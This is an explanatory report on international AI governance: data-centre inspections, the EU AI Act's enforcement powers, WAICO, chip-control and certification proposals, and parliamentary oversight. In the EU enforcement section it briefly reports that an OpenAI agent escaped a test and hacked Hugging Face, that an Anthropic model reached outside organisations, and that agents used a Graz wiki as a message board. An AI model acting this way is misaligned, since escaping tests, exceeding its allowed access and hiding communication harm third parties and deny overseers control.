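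The inspectors first measure the rooms against the floor plans and follow the main power cables, in case some of them lead to undeclared machines. They then pick 50 servers at random. Each server's chips sign a fresh report of what they are running, and the inspectors compare it with the certified fingerprint. If ten of the 250 servers were running something else, the chance of catching at least one would be

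1 − (200/250 × 199/249 × … × 191/241) ≈ 90%.

If only one server were running something else, the chance of finding it would be 20%. Random checks are much more likely to find a large breach than a small one. Repeated visits improve the odds if the host cannot predict which servers the inspectors will choose.

Outsiders can next check whether the host's log accounts for all the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 2,000 chips provide 1,440,000 chip-hours. The log shows 900,000 hours spent answering requests and 360,000 hours idle or under repair. That leaves 180,000 hours unaccounted for, equivalent to 250 chips running all month. This is far too little to train a frontier model, but it is enough to matter, because Meta reported using about 184,000 hours on older, slower chips to train the smallest of its Llama 2 models in 2023.

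The host explains that it ran a secret military exercise and kept those requests out of the shared log. Under managed access it has to offer other evidence, so it lets two inspectors examine power and network records with the names and contents hidden. Training usually keeps many chips working in sync for days and exchanging large amounts of data, while answering requests produces shorter, more irregular bursts of activity. The records for 150,000 of the missing hours look like these bursts, but the records for the other 30,000 are incomplete.

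The inspectors report that they found the certified model on every server they checked and saw no sign of a large training run, but that 30,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. They ask the host to log future exercises in a sealed file and deposit the file's fingerprint the same day. The host may dispute the findings in writing but may not edit them.

Outsiders can check almost nothing about compliance with the ban on selecting targets. An officer who asks the certified model to choose a building to bomb leaves the same outward record as one who asks it to plan a supply route. Mass surveillance might show up as an implausible volume of requests, but a search for a few hundred dissidents would not. The two uses that Anthropic refused to allow are among the hardest for outsiders to detect because they depend on the purpose of a request. To enforce such limits, someone with clearance has to read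 a sample of the prompts, and that person must not report to the officers who wrote them.

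## How much authority states give to international AI bodies

The inspectors in that example could count chips and report what they found, but they could not make the host switch anything off. Such a body's powers depend on delegation, in which a state authorizes an international body to decide or act on its behalf. Most states have let international AI bodies do little more than advise them. The European Union (EU) is the main exception, because the European Commission can order a company to withdraw an AI model from all 27 member states.

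| Power | What a state gives up | What it keeps | AI bodies that have the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Very little, though it may have to answer awkward findings in public | Every decision | The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue |
| Set standards | Some freedom to write its own laws, if the standard is binding | Enforcement | The OECD and UNESCO; the Council of Europe, once its convention is in force |
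| Test jointly | Some secrecy about its methods and results | The choice of what to do about a bad result | The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Certify | The last word on whether its regulation is good enough | Its own regulator, and the option of doing without a certificate | None |
| Inspect | Privacy at the sites it opens | Whatever the treaty does not let inspectors see | None for governments' data centres; the European Commission can examine companies' models |
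| Order | The final decision on the matters it hands over | All other matters, and the right to leave | The European Commission |

### Advice, standards and joint tests

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. Both can inform governments but cannot bind them. Even so, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, joined only by Paraguay.

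Advice can still shape what governments talk about. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told a Security Council meeting in September that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

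Many more states support voluntary AI standards than binding ones. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) compares the main texts. All 38 members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and eight other states support its AI principles. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, got 193 countries to agree to its recommendation on AI ethics. Neither text legally binds governments or companies.

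The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a binding convention on AI. A government that ratifies it must keep its own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to complain. The government may choose how to apply those principles to private companies. The convention exempts national security, so it would not cover a model on an intelligence agency's isolated servers. The EU and 18 countries had signed by March 2026, but Golpayegani and colleagues found that none had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

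The network for joint testing began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and dropped the word "safety" when it changed its name in December 2025. Its members have run the same tests on the same models and compared results, for example to see whether safeguards weaken in languages other than English. When one member finds a fault, the others learn about it but don't have to act on it.

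Several governments now want a body with more power. In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint call for one. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed it (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The signatories ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes agreed levels of capability (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026).

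Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability board". Its name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. That body's members review one another's financial rules, but its recommendations have no legal force. A technology board with the same design would rely on publicity and peer pressure. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 3 December that governments needed to set something up very quickly.

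*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments and leading AI companies promised in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Such a pledge can take effect immediately, but no one can enforce it against a company that withholds warnings.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, describes these aims in detail but mentions no power to test models, inspect data centres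 or give orders. For now, WAICO belongs with the advisory bodies near the top of the table.

Its rule for admitting members is more distinctive than its powers. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared it with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. They scored how strongly each one emphasises certain principles and combined the scores as

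orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. Most Western-led bodies admit states that share certain values, while WAICO's proposed design opened membership to any sovereign state. UN bodies are equally open but give more weight to human rights. No established organisation combined open membership with WAICO's emphasis on sovereignty and development.

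Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They judged WAICO by its founders' promises but several rivals by finished laws, an imbalance they acknowledge. They gave WAICO one point out of five for organisation because in June it had no published budget or voting rules. The signed agreement should raise that score, but a state deciding whether to join still needs to know who will fund WAICO and which members could outvote it.

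### Who makes and enforces the EU's rules

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, which binds companies as well as governments and needs no national law to take effect. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then had to agree on the text. The Council can pass such laws with the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. A government can therefore have to obey a law it voted against, though all 27 endorsed the AI Act's final text.

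Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise most high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a public benefit. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude, so member states give up the power to police those developers separately under the Act. They keep control of military and national-security uses, which the Act exempts.

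Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's four powers over developers:

1. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92 it can test a model, or have experts test it, and demand the access they need.
3. Under Article 93 it can order a developer to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
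4. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fixed sum is higher for companies with a turnover below €500 million, while a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The Commission can also fine a developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Before issuing an order, it normally holds talks with the developer, and it can make any commitments the developer offers binding. Developers can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

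Governments can influence this process but cannot veto a recall. Each has a representative on the AI Board, which the Commission must consult before it tests a model under Article 92. A committee of national officials can block some of the Commission's detailed rules, and any government can ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul a decision. But if the Commission withdrew a model that German ministries used over the internet, the ministries would lose access even if the German government objected.

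The European Parliament's powers are mostly indirect. It can question commissioners, refuse to approve the accounts and go to court. It can also dismiss the whole Commission if two-thirds of the votes cast, representing a majority of all members, are in favour. Parliament can veto some changes to the Act. For example, the Commission can by itself alter the amount of training computation at which a model faces the strictest duties, but Parliament or the Council can stop the change by objecting within three months. Neither Parliament nor the Council can order the Commission to fine a particular company or drop a case.

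Parliament and the Council can also amend the law, but only the Commission can propose an amendment. In 2026 the two postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. National governments were not ready for the original dates. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which authority would act as their contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

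A recall is less effective when a model is privately hosted. The Commission's order goes to the developer, which can switch off a remote service but cannot remove a copy from a ministry's air-gapped machines, so the ministry would have to do that itself. If the ministry used the model only for defence, the Act would not apply to that use.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe, says supervision had been very cooperative until then. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies.

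Cornelißen reports that more than 30 developers received the August requests, mainly companies that were not already talking to the AI Office informally. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one, even though those two had caused the summer's most serious incidents. The OpenAI agent that escaped from a test in July had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations.

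On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Six days later a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In April, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, had no access to Mythos. The EU's larger market and new powers may explain why ENISA got access when ANSSI had not, although Anthropic was also choosing to widen access.

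In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November it asked the companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

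The Commission may not have the legal power to go much further in these cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and developers could argue that an escaped prototype was never on the market. The Commission could answer that their duty to manage serious risks also covers a model's development, and a court may have to decide.

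So far the Commission has used the first of its four powers, threatened to use the third and announced no fines. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, removed two models from the market in one evening. The Commission's slower procedure lets a company respond before receiving an order, a chance Anthropic did not get in June, but it is much less useful if an AI agent is already breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

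Some members of the European Parliament want faster action. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. In November, two others signed an open letter urging the leaders of EU member states to ensure that the Act is fully enforced, including through fines and the removal of models from the market. Uuk reports that the letter also points out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to develop the ability to check those declarations. Uuk's newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation.

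### Certifying national regulators instead of companies

Few countries outside Europe would accept a foreign executive that could give orders to their companies. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper. They would create an International AI Organization that certifies jurisdictions, meaning a country's laws and regulators, and leaves companies to those regulators. It would work as follows:

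1. Member states agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. Each state writes those standards into its own law and appoints a regulator to apply them to companies.
3. The international organisation audits the law and the regulator, and certifies the state if both are good enough.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified states. They may also stop exporting advanced chips and other AI inputs to them.
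5. A state that lets its standards slip loses its certificate, and with it the trade, until it puts things right.

Keeping these trade restrictions can itself be a condition of certification, so a member cannot quietly go on dealing with an outsider.

Trager and colleagues modelled the idea on existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, not airlines. When the United States finds that a foreign authority falls short of the organisation's standards, it stops that country's airlines from adding American routes. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Foreign banks treat listed countries with more suspicion. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of laws to get off it, though no treaty obliged it to.

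A certified state keeps its own regulator, courts and penalties. It gives up the right to be the only judge of whether they are adequate. The threat of losing trade works only if enough markets take part. Suppose a country earns *T* a year from exports that rely on AI and would pay *c* a year to meet the standards. If certified states buy a share *s* of those exports, the country gains by joining when

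*sT* > *c*.

If exports are worth $10 billion and costs are $3 billion, certified states would have to buy more than 30% of the exports. A few small founding states could not buy that much, so the scheme depends on large markets joining early. It would be hardest to start without the United States, because founders that banned uncertified American AI would lose access to most of the leading models.

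The import ban would also be hard to enforce on some goods. A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car door whether an engineer used AI to design it. Members would probably have to begin with products whose use of AI is obvious, such as cloud services and the models themselves. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict what a defence ministry could host.

### Inspections backed by control of chips

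Belfield, who also designed the American-led partnership for building a frontier model, would add inspectors and use chips as the incentive. His plan starts with national rules requiring companies to notify their government before training a frontier model, protect the weights, report how they use large data centres and share safety test results. Later, regulators might approve each training run in advance, as they do for rocket launches.

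An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national rules and monitor whether states followed them. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology as well as police it, so that countries without frontier developers had a reason to join. Belfield proposes building it gradually from the testing network, starting with joint evaluations, with trial inspections of data centres only in the fifth phase.

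Belfield compares his proposed Secure Chips Agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would put pressure on states by allowing only those whose regulation the agency had certified to import the most advanced AI chips. Manufacturers would give each chip an identity number, a registry would record its owner, and auditors would make random checks that the chip was where its owner said. Belfield thinks AI chips could be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

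However, those companies are in a handful of countries. A state that buys chips would give the agency's founders a formal version of the power the US Commerce Department already uses. The state might gain predictability if the agency applied published criteria and could not refuse chips over an unrelated trade dispute.

Belfield's plan would barely touch most governments that host a model privately. The rules he wanted to build on apply to training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations. A chip like Nvidia's H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so the 2,000-chip site in the inspection example would need

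10²⁶ ÷ (2,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 125 million seconds,

or about four years, to reach the threshold. Nearly all the intrusion would fall on the few countries where companies train frontier models. Belfield accepts that his plans lose much of their point if better methods let developers reach the frontier with less computing power or with machines scattered across many sites.

### A binding limit on the most advanced AI

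Some proposals would forbid the most dangerous development instead of supervising it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Its supporters argued that separate national efforts cannot manage a technology that crosses borders (Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025)). Gizmodo reported that they left governments to choose the limits but wanted a list of prohibitions, reliable verification and an independent body to oversee both. Weeks before the deadline, Canada was still trying to set up a board.

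In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI, published a far more specific draft. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². The coalition would also ban research that could make these limits useless, such as work on much more efficient training. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. People could keep using many existing models.

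This limit is severe. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, 20 times the proposed maximum. The 2,000-chip site could pass the limit in about two weeks, so inspectors would have good reason to watch it. The agreement would also cover many private hosts that Belfield's own plan does not, and even a ministry with three ordinary eight-chip servers.

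The case for accepting such intrusion is that a state cannot repair the damage after someone builds a system nobody can control. The case against is that governments would give up medical and economic gains to avert a danger whose likelihood experts dispute, and that a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead. The institute concedes that the political will for its agreement does not exist. Support for preparing for a slowdown has nonetheless spread to the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that staff from several leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to back an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

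### American, Chinese and domestic objections

President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has argued that AI will not bring a better future if bureaucracies and central control hold it back. The administration thinks countries should govern AI at home and get the technology through trade with the United States. Kratsios promises foreign buyers "sovereign policies within your borders, under your control", according to the essay *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*. Jacob Helberg of the State Department prefers coalitions of trusted partners, such as Pax Silica, and calls it a trap for a country to try to own all its technology.

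This position has strengths. A global regulator's mistake would take effect everywhere at once, whereas countries with different rules can learn from one another. American voters also could not easily remove its officials. But the Commerce Department's order in June took two models away from users worldwide without their governments' consent. According to the essay, neither Kratsios nor Helberg explains what would stop this from happening again. The United States is defending its freedom to decide alone, which also subjects its foreign customers to control from abroad.

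The Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters are worried about AI, and the EU hopes that American policy will now soften. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects talks with Congress on global governance to take time. Trump remains in charge of foreign policy, so a treaty still needs his support.

China supports international bodies but holds that every state should have an equal place in them, whatever its political system. Its official plan for global AI governance lists respect for sovereignty among its main principles, alongside development, fairness and keeping AI safe and controllable. In China's view, when rich democracies set the rules in groups that admit only like-minded states, they exclude most of the countries that the rules will affect. At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly said that "every nation needs a seat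 at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

China gives up little by accepting equal membership in WAICO while the organisation has no power over its members. An agency that could inspect Chinese data centres would be a much harder test of China's commitment to equal membership. China has accepted inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so respect for sovereignty need not rule out inspections of data centres, but it does make China more likely to insist that they treat every member alike.

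Others think domestic oversight should come first, and that private bodies should do much of it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several competing organisations to certify AI companies. Companies would join voluntarily and in return be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up, since developers change their models almost weekly and a threshold that now covers only frontier developers will soon cover small firms too. He would therefore certify whole companies, including their security and internal practices. He also thinks nobody can yet know what rules the world will need once advanced AI has spread, which is a reason not to fix them in a treaty now.

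Ball's certifiers could start work years before an international agency, but they would answer to the government that authorised them. A Canadian hospital attacked by someone misusing an American model would have no say in how the certifier worked, and the developer might be immune from the hospital's lawsuit. Belfield also begins with domestic rules, so the two mainly disagree about whether anyone abroad should eventually oversee those rules.

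### Why acting alone can leave a state with less control

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on research by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment, finds that middle powers and emerging economies that want AI sovereignty worry mostly about dependence, foreign companies extracting their data and wealth, and subordination to a great power. They tend to see cyberattacks, engineered diseases and runaway AI agents as remote threats. For many poorer countries, the loss of informal jobs is more immediate. The memo draws on an expert workshop held on 17 June 2026, five days after the Commerce Department's order, when dependence on the United States was a prominent concern.

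The memo predicted that this could change once powerful models caused serious harm across borders. The September call came after such incidents and cites AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Its signatories include South Africa and Turkey as well as rich European countries. This suggests some change, though 20-odd governments are a small share of the world's total.

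The argument for delegating authority starts from those incidents. Austria could not have prevented OpenAI's agents from using the wiki in Graz by regulating Austrian companies more strictly. Although it had full legal authority over its territory, it had almost no practical influence over a laboratory in California. It has some influence through the Commission, because OpenAI has to answer the EU's questions or risk a fine. Austria gained its share of that influence by giving up the power to act separately, which it could hardly have used against a company of that size.

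A simple calculation illustrates the general case. Suppose five countries have frontier developers, and each has a 2% chance per year of letting out a model that causes serious harm everywhere. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

If one country eliminated the risk from its own developers, its citizens would still face a 7.8% risk from the other four countries, whereas halving the risk in all five would lower the total to 4.9%. A country with no frontier developer cannot reduce this risk by regulating companies at home, although it can strengthen its defences.

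The calculation assumes that joint oversight works. A captured or incompetent agency could leave the risk unchanged and make national governments careless. The argument also applies only to harm that crosses borders, so it doesn't justify letting an international body decide how a tax office words its chatbot's answers or which model a court uses for translation.

The benefits of delegation most clearly outweigh the drawbacks when states share reports of serious incidents. A state that joined a binding scheme could no longer keep an embarrassing failure secret, but it would get early warning of failures in other countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for fast and accurate incident reporting at the same Security Council meeting as Bengio. Organizations that host models privately would have to report too, because a ministry with an air-gapped model may be the only one that knows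 when the model has gone wrong.

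## How legislatures and courts control hosted AI and delegated powers

A government that reports its AI failures to an international body may still hide them from its own parliament. Hosting a model on national servers keeps foreign governments out but gives legislators and judges no new right to see how ministries use it.

The Dutch government had full control of SyRI, a system that combined official records to flag people who might commit welfare fraud. The government would not disclose how SyRI calculated the risk. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the use of SyRI, partly because the secrecy prevented anyone from checking whether the system discriminated against poor or immigrant neighbourhoods.

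### National AI without public control

In *How National AI Clouds Undermine Democracy*, Chhimpa (2025) argues that agreements between governments and cloud companies often keep legislators from knowing who can access the data and who controls the system. The essay explains why this matters, but it gives weaker evidence of how common the secrecy is, because it names projects in France and Abu Dhabi without quoting any contract. Chhimpa wants independent boards that can audit systems and reject particular uses, and national laws that limit what the state may do with the data. Canada already requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems, publish the results and give people a way to challenge decisions. However, its directive exempts national-security systems, which are the ones a government is most likely to host in private.

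Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025*, a survey of 72 countries, warns that repressive governments may use "sovereign" AI for censorship and surveillance. China and Vietnam require chatbots to follow the ruling party's line on sensitive topics. In Thailand, which heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, a state agency has released a model trained to "understand Thai context and culture".

Foreign models can bring censorship with them. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, which shares two authors with the survey, describes a test of the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. The chatbot had more information about labour organising in China than Gemini or ChatGPT did, but suppressed more of it. A ministry that hosts a foreign model may therefore get answers that another government has shaped.

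In March 2025, Iran announced a national AI platform designed to keep working even if the country lost all access to the global internet. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that less than a year later, the government cut most Iranians off for about 88 days. Such a platform protects a ministry from a foreign shutdown, but it also makes it easier for a government to disconnect its own people.

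Most of these governments censored and spied on their citizens long before they had modern AI, and Freedom House does not measure how much AI has added. It also accepts that governments have good reasons to invest, such as protecting sensitive data and supporting neglected languages. So the evidence shows a serious risk where courts and parliaments are weak, but not that national hosting makes a democracy less free.

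### Telling legislators about secret uses

Governments cannot publish every military or intelligence use of AI, so many democracies let a small committee of legislators see secret material. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines whether six of these committees could oversee autonomous cyberattacks. It proposes that a government notify its committee within 72 hours of authorising an AI system to carry out an attack that could affect civilian infrastructure.

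The notice would identify the targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had established who was responsible and weighed the likely harm. The committee could then question the officials in a closed session and publish a censored summary. Malik and colleagues reason that it is easy to give a false assurance in writing, but several officials would struggle to keep a false story consistent under questioning.

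Six committees were scored on their legal access to secrets, power to compel evidence, closed sessions, public findings and remit over AI or cyber operations. Five of the six have some legal claim to secret information and can meet in private, but most of them may not examine the operation that a notice would describe.

| Committee | Right to secret information | Obstacle to receiving the notice |
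|---|---|---|
| United States: House and Senate intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action; military cyber operations go to other committees |
| United Kingdom: Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | It generally cannot examine an operation still in progress |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, present or planned |
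| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | The law excludes current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | The government must inform it but can sometimes refuse | It oversees the intelligence services, not the armed forces' cyber units |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | No | It has no right to secret operational briefings |

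Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the American pair of committees, could lawfully receive the notice today, and only for covert action. The Pentagon must notify Congress in writing within 48 hours of an operation to kill or capture a particular person, but it reports offensive cyber operations in quarterly briefings. Elsewhere, legislators generally got access to secrets on the understanding that they would not interfere in current operations.

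Under Canada's compromise, a minister can block the country's security committee from reviewing an ongoing operation, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee within 72 hours of authorising the operation.

The scores are the researchers' own reading of the statutes. To check them, the researchers had three copies of a language model score the committees separately. The copies agreed with one another on 30 of 36 items but matched the researchers exactly on only 53%, often marking "partial" where the researchers had marked "yes". All three agreed that only the American committees could clearly receive a notice. But "could lawfully receive" is too strong a test for Britain, where the 2013 Justice and Security Act lets the committee consider operational information that the agencies volunteer, although the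 committee has no right to demand the notice.

A cyberattack may be over long before the proposal's 72 hours are up, so the notice would create a record for later review but could not prevent a mistake. No one has tested whether the threat of questioning would keep officials honest.

The study concerns cyberattacks, but other uses of hosted AI may be easier to oversee. For example, if an intelligence agency installs a model to search intercepted messages, it gains a lasting capability that legislators can discuss without examining any particular operation. Several of these committees could probably receive notice of it under existing law. A parliament could require notice of every new model and category of use.

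### From negotiation to withdrawal

When a state delegates a power to an international body, its government decides what it wants and negotiates the terms. It then gets whatever approval its constitution requires and changes domestic law where necessary. After that, the body may make new rules, and the state may review the arrangement or leave. The table compares the main checks in three countries.

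| Stage | United States | United Kingdom | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate and negotiation | The president negotiates; Congress can set goals by law, as it has for trade | Ministers negotiate without a mandate from Parliament | The government negotiates; on EU matters it must inform parliament early and consider its opinion |
| Approval | The Senate, both houses of Congress or the president alone, depending on the type of agreement | Parliament has 21 sitting days to object | Parliament must pass a law for major treaties and those that affect legislation |
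| Implementing law | Congress must legislate unless the treaty takes effect directly | Parliament must legislate if domestic law has to change | The approval law brings the treaty into German law |
| Later rule changes | New rules usually need a basis in American law | Parliament can object to treaty amendments, but not to most decisions made under a treaty | Amendments need a new law; decisions within the approved programme do not |
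| Review | Courts can strike down laws and regulations | Courts can overturn ministers' decisions but not Acts of Parliament | The Constitutional Court can review the approval law before ratification |
| Withdrawal | Presidents have often withdrawn alone, but a 2023 law forbids this for NATO | Ministers decide, unless leaving would remove rights in domestic law | The government can usually end an ordinary treaty |

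The US constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. Presidents usually avoid this vote by making executive agreements, which account for more than nine in ten US international agreements since the Second World War. Some of these rest on laws that both houses passed, and others on the president's own powers. A president could probably agree alone to exchange warnings about AI incidents, but would need Congress's approval to create new fines for American companies. The administration rejected global governance in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), so any such agreement is hypothetical while that position holds.

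In Britain, the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires ministers to present a treaty to Parliament 21 sitting days before ratifying it. If the House of Commons votes against the treaty, ministers must explain why they still want to ratify it and wait another 21 sitting days. The Commons can block the treaty indefinitely by repeating its objection. The House of Lords can only force ministers to give reasons. In exceptional cases, ministers can skip the waiting period.

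The Commons has never used this power. The government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and does not have to schedule a debate, so a treaty can pass because MPs had no chance to oppose it. Parliament has more control over the laws that implement treaties, because a treaty alone does not allow ministers to fine a company or give inspectors a right of entry.

In Germany, the Bundestag, the elected chamber, must pass a law approving any treaty that governs the country's political relations or deals with matters for federal legislation. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, also takes part. A treaty that let an international body inspect German data centres would almost certainly need such a law. Opponents can then ask the Federal Constitutional Court to stop ratification while it decides whether the treaty gives away too much power.

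### Changes after ratification

A parliament may approve a modest treaty whose governing body later makes far-reaching decisions. An American court considered this problem in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), which concerned the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty banned the pesticide methyl bromide in rich countries from 2005 but let its members approve "critical uses" at their meetings.

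The members set limits for American farmers and conditions on using up existing stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for allowing more new production than those conditions permitted. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that it could not enforce the members' decisions because they were political commitments, not American law. It added that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional doubts, since Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body.

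An international AI body's decisions might therefore bind the United States abroad but have no force in an American court until Congress or a regulator put them into domestic law. This requirement protects voters from rules their representatives never approved. In this case, it also let the executive avoid conditions its own diplomats had accepted.

The ruling does not stop Congress from linking American law to a treaty. The Clean Air Act already requires the agency to phase out a chemical faster if the Montreal Protocol's members tighten its timetable. Congress could write a similar rule for AI tests, but a developer might challenge it as an unlawful delegation.

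The Treaty of Lisbon gave the EU new powers and let governments switch some decisions from unanimity to majority voting without negotiating another treaty. In June 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the treaty but struck down part of an accompanying law because it gave the German parliament too little say. The government may now agree to such a switch only after parliament passes a law approving it, and parliament's silence does not count as approval.

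The court also listed areas in which national parliaments must keep meaningful power, including criminal law, the use of force by the police and army, basic decisions about taxes and spending, welfare, and culturally sensitive matters such as schools and family law. Critics objected that the constitution contains no such list. Germany still ratified the treaty that September, after parliament passed stronger laws.

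A body that set safety tests for commercial models would probably not intrude on these protected areas, but one that could tell German police which model to use, or decide how a model assesses welfare claims, might. Much would depend on how precisely parliament had defined the body's task. In 2001 the court let the government accept a new NATO strategy without another parliamentary vote because the strategy stayed within the programme of the original treaty. If a treaty only required an AI body to "keep AI safe", almost any new rule would fit its programme.

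National review can also create problems for the other members. In 2020 the German court declared part of a European Central Bank bond-buying programme beyond the EU's powers, although the EU's own court had upheld it. If every member's courts could make the final decision on AI rules, a developer could look for the country whose courts were most likely to reject them.

### Memoranda and voluntary accords

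Governments can avoid most of these checks by making promises that are not legally binding. Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not binding, and neither is Australia's 2026 memorandum with Anthropic. A memorandum with a company is not a treaty, so the British government does not have to put it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the Australian government does not have to send it to the parliamentary committee that normally reviews treaties.

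There is a reasonable case for such memoranda, because AI changes quickly and a government can test an arrangement before asking legislators to make it permanent. A memorandum also cannot override the law, force a citizen to do anything or stop a later government from leaving. Britain published its three texts, so members of Parliament can question ministers about them.

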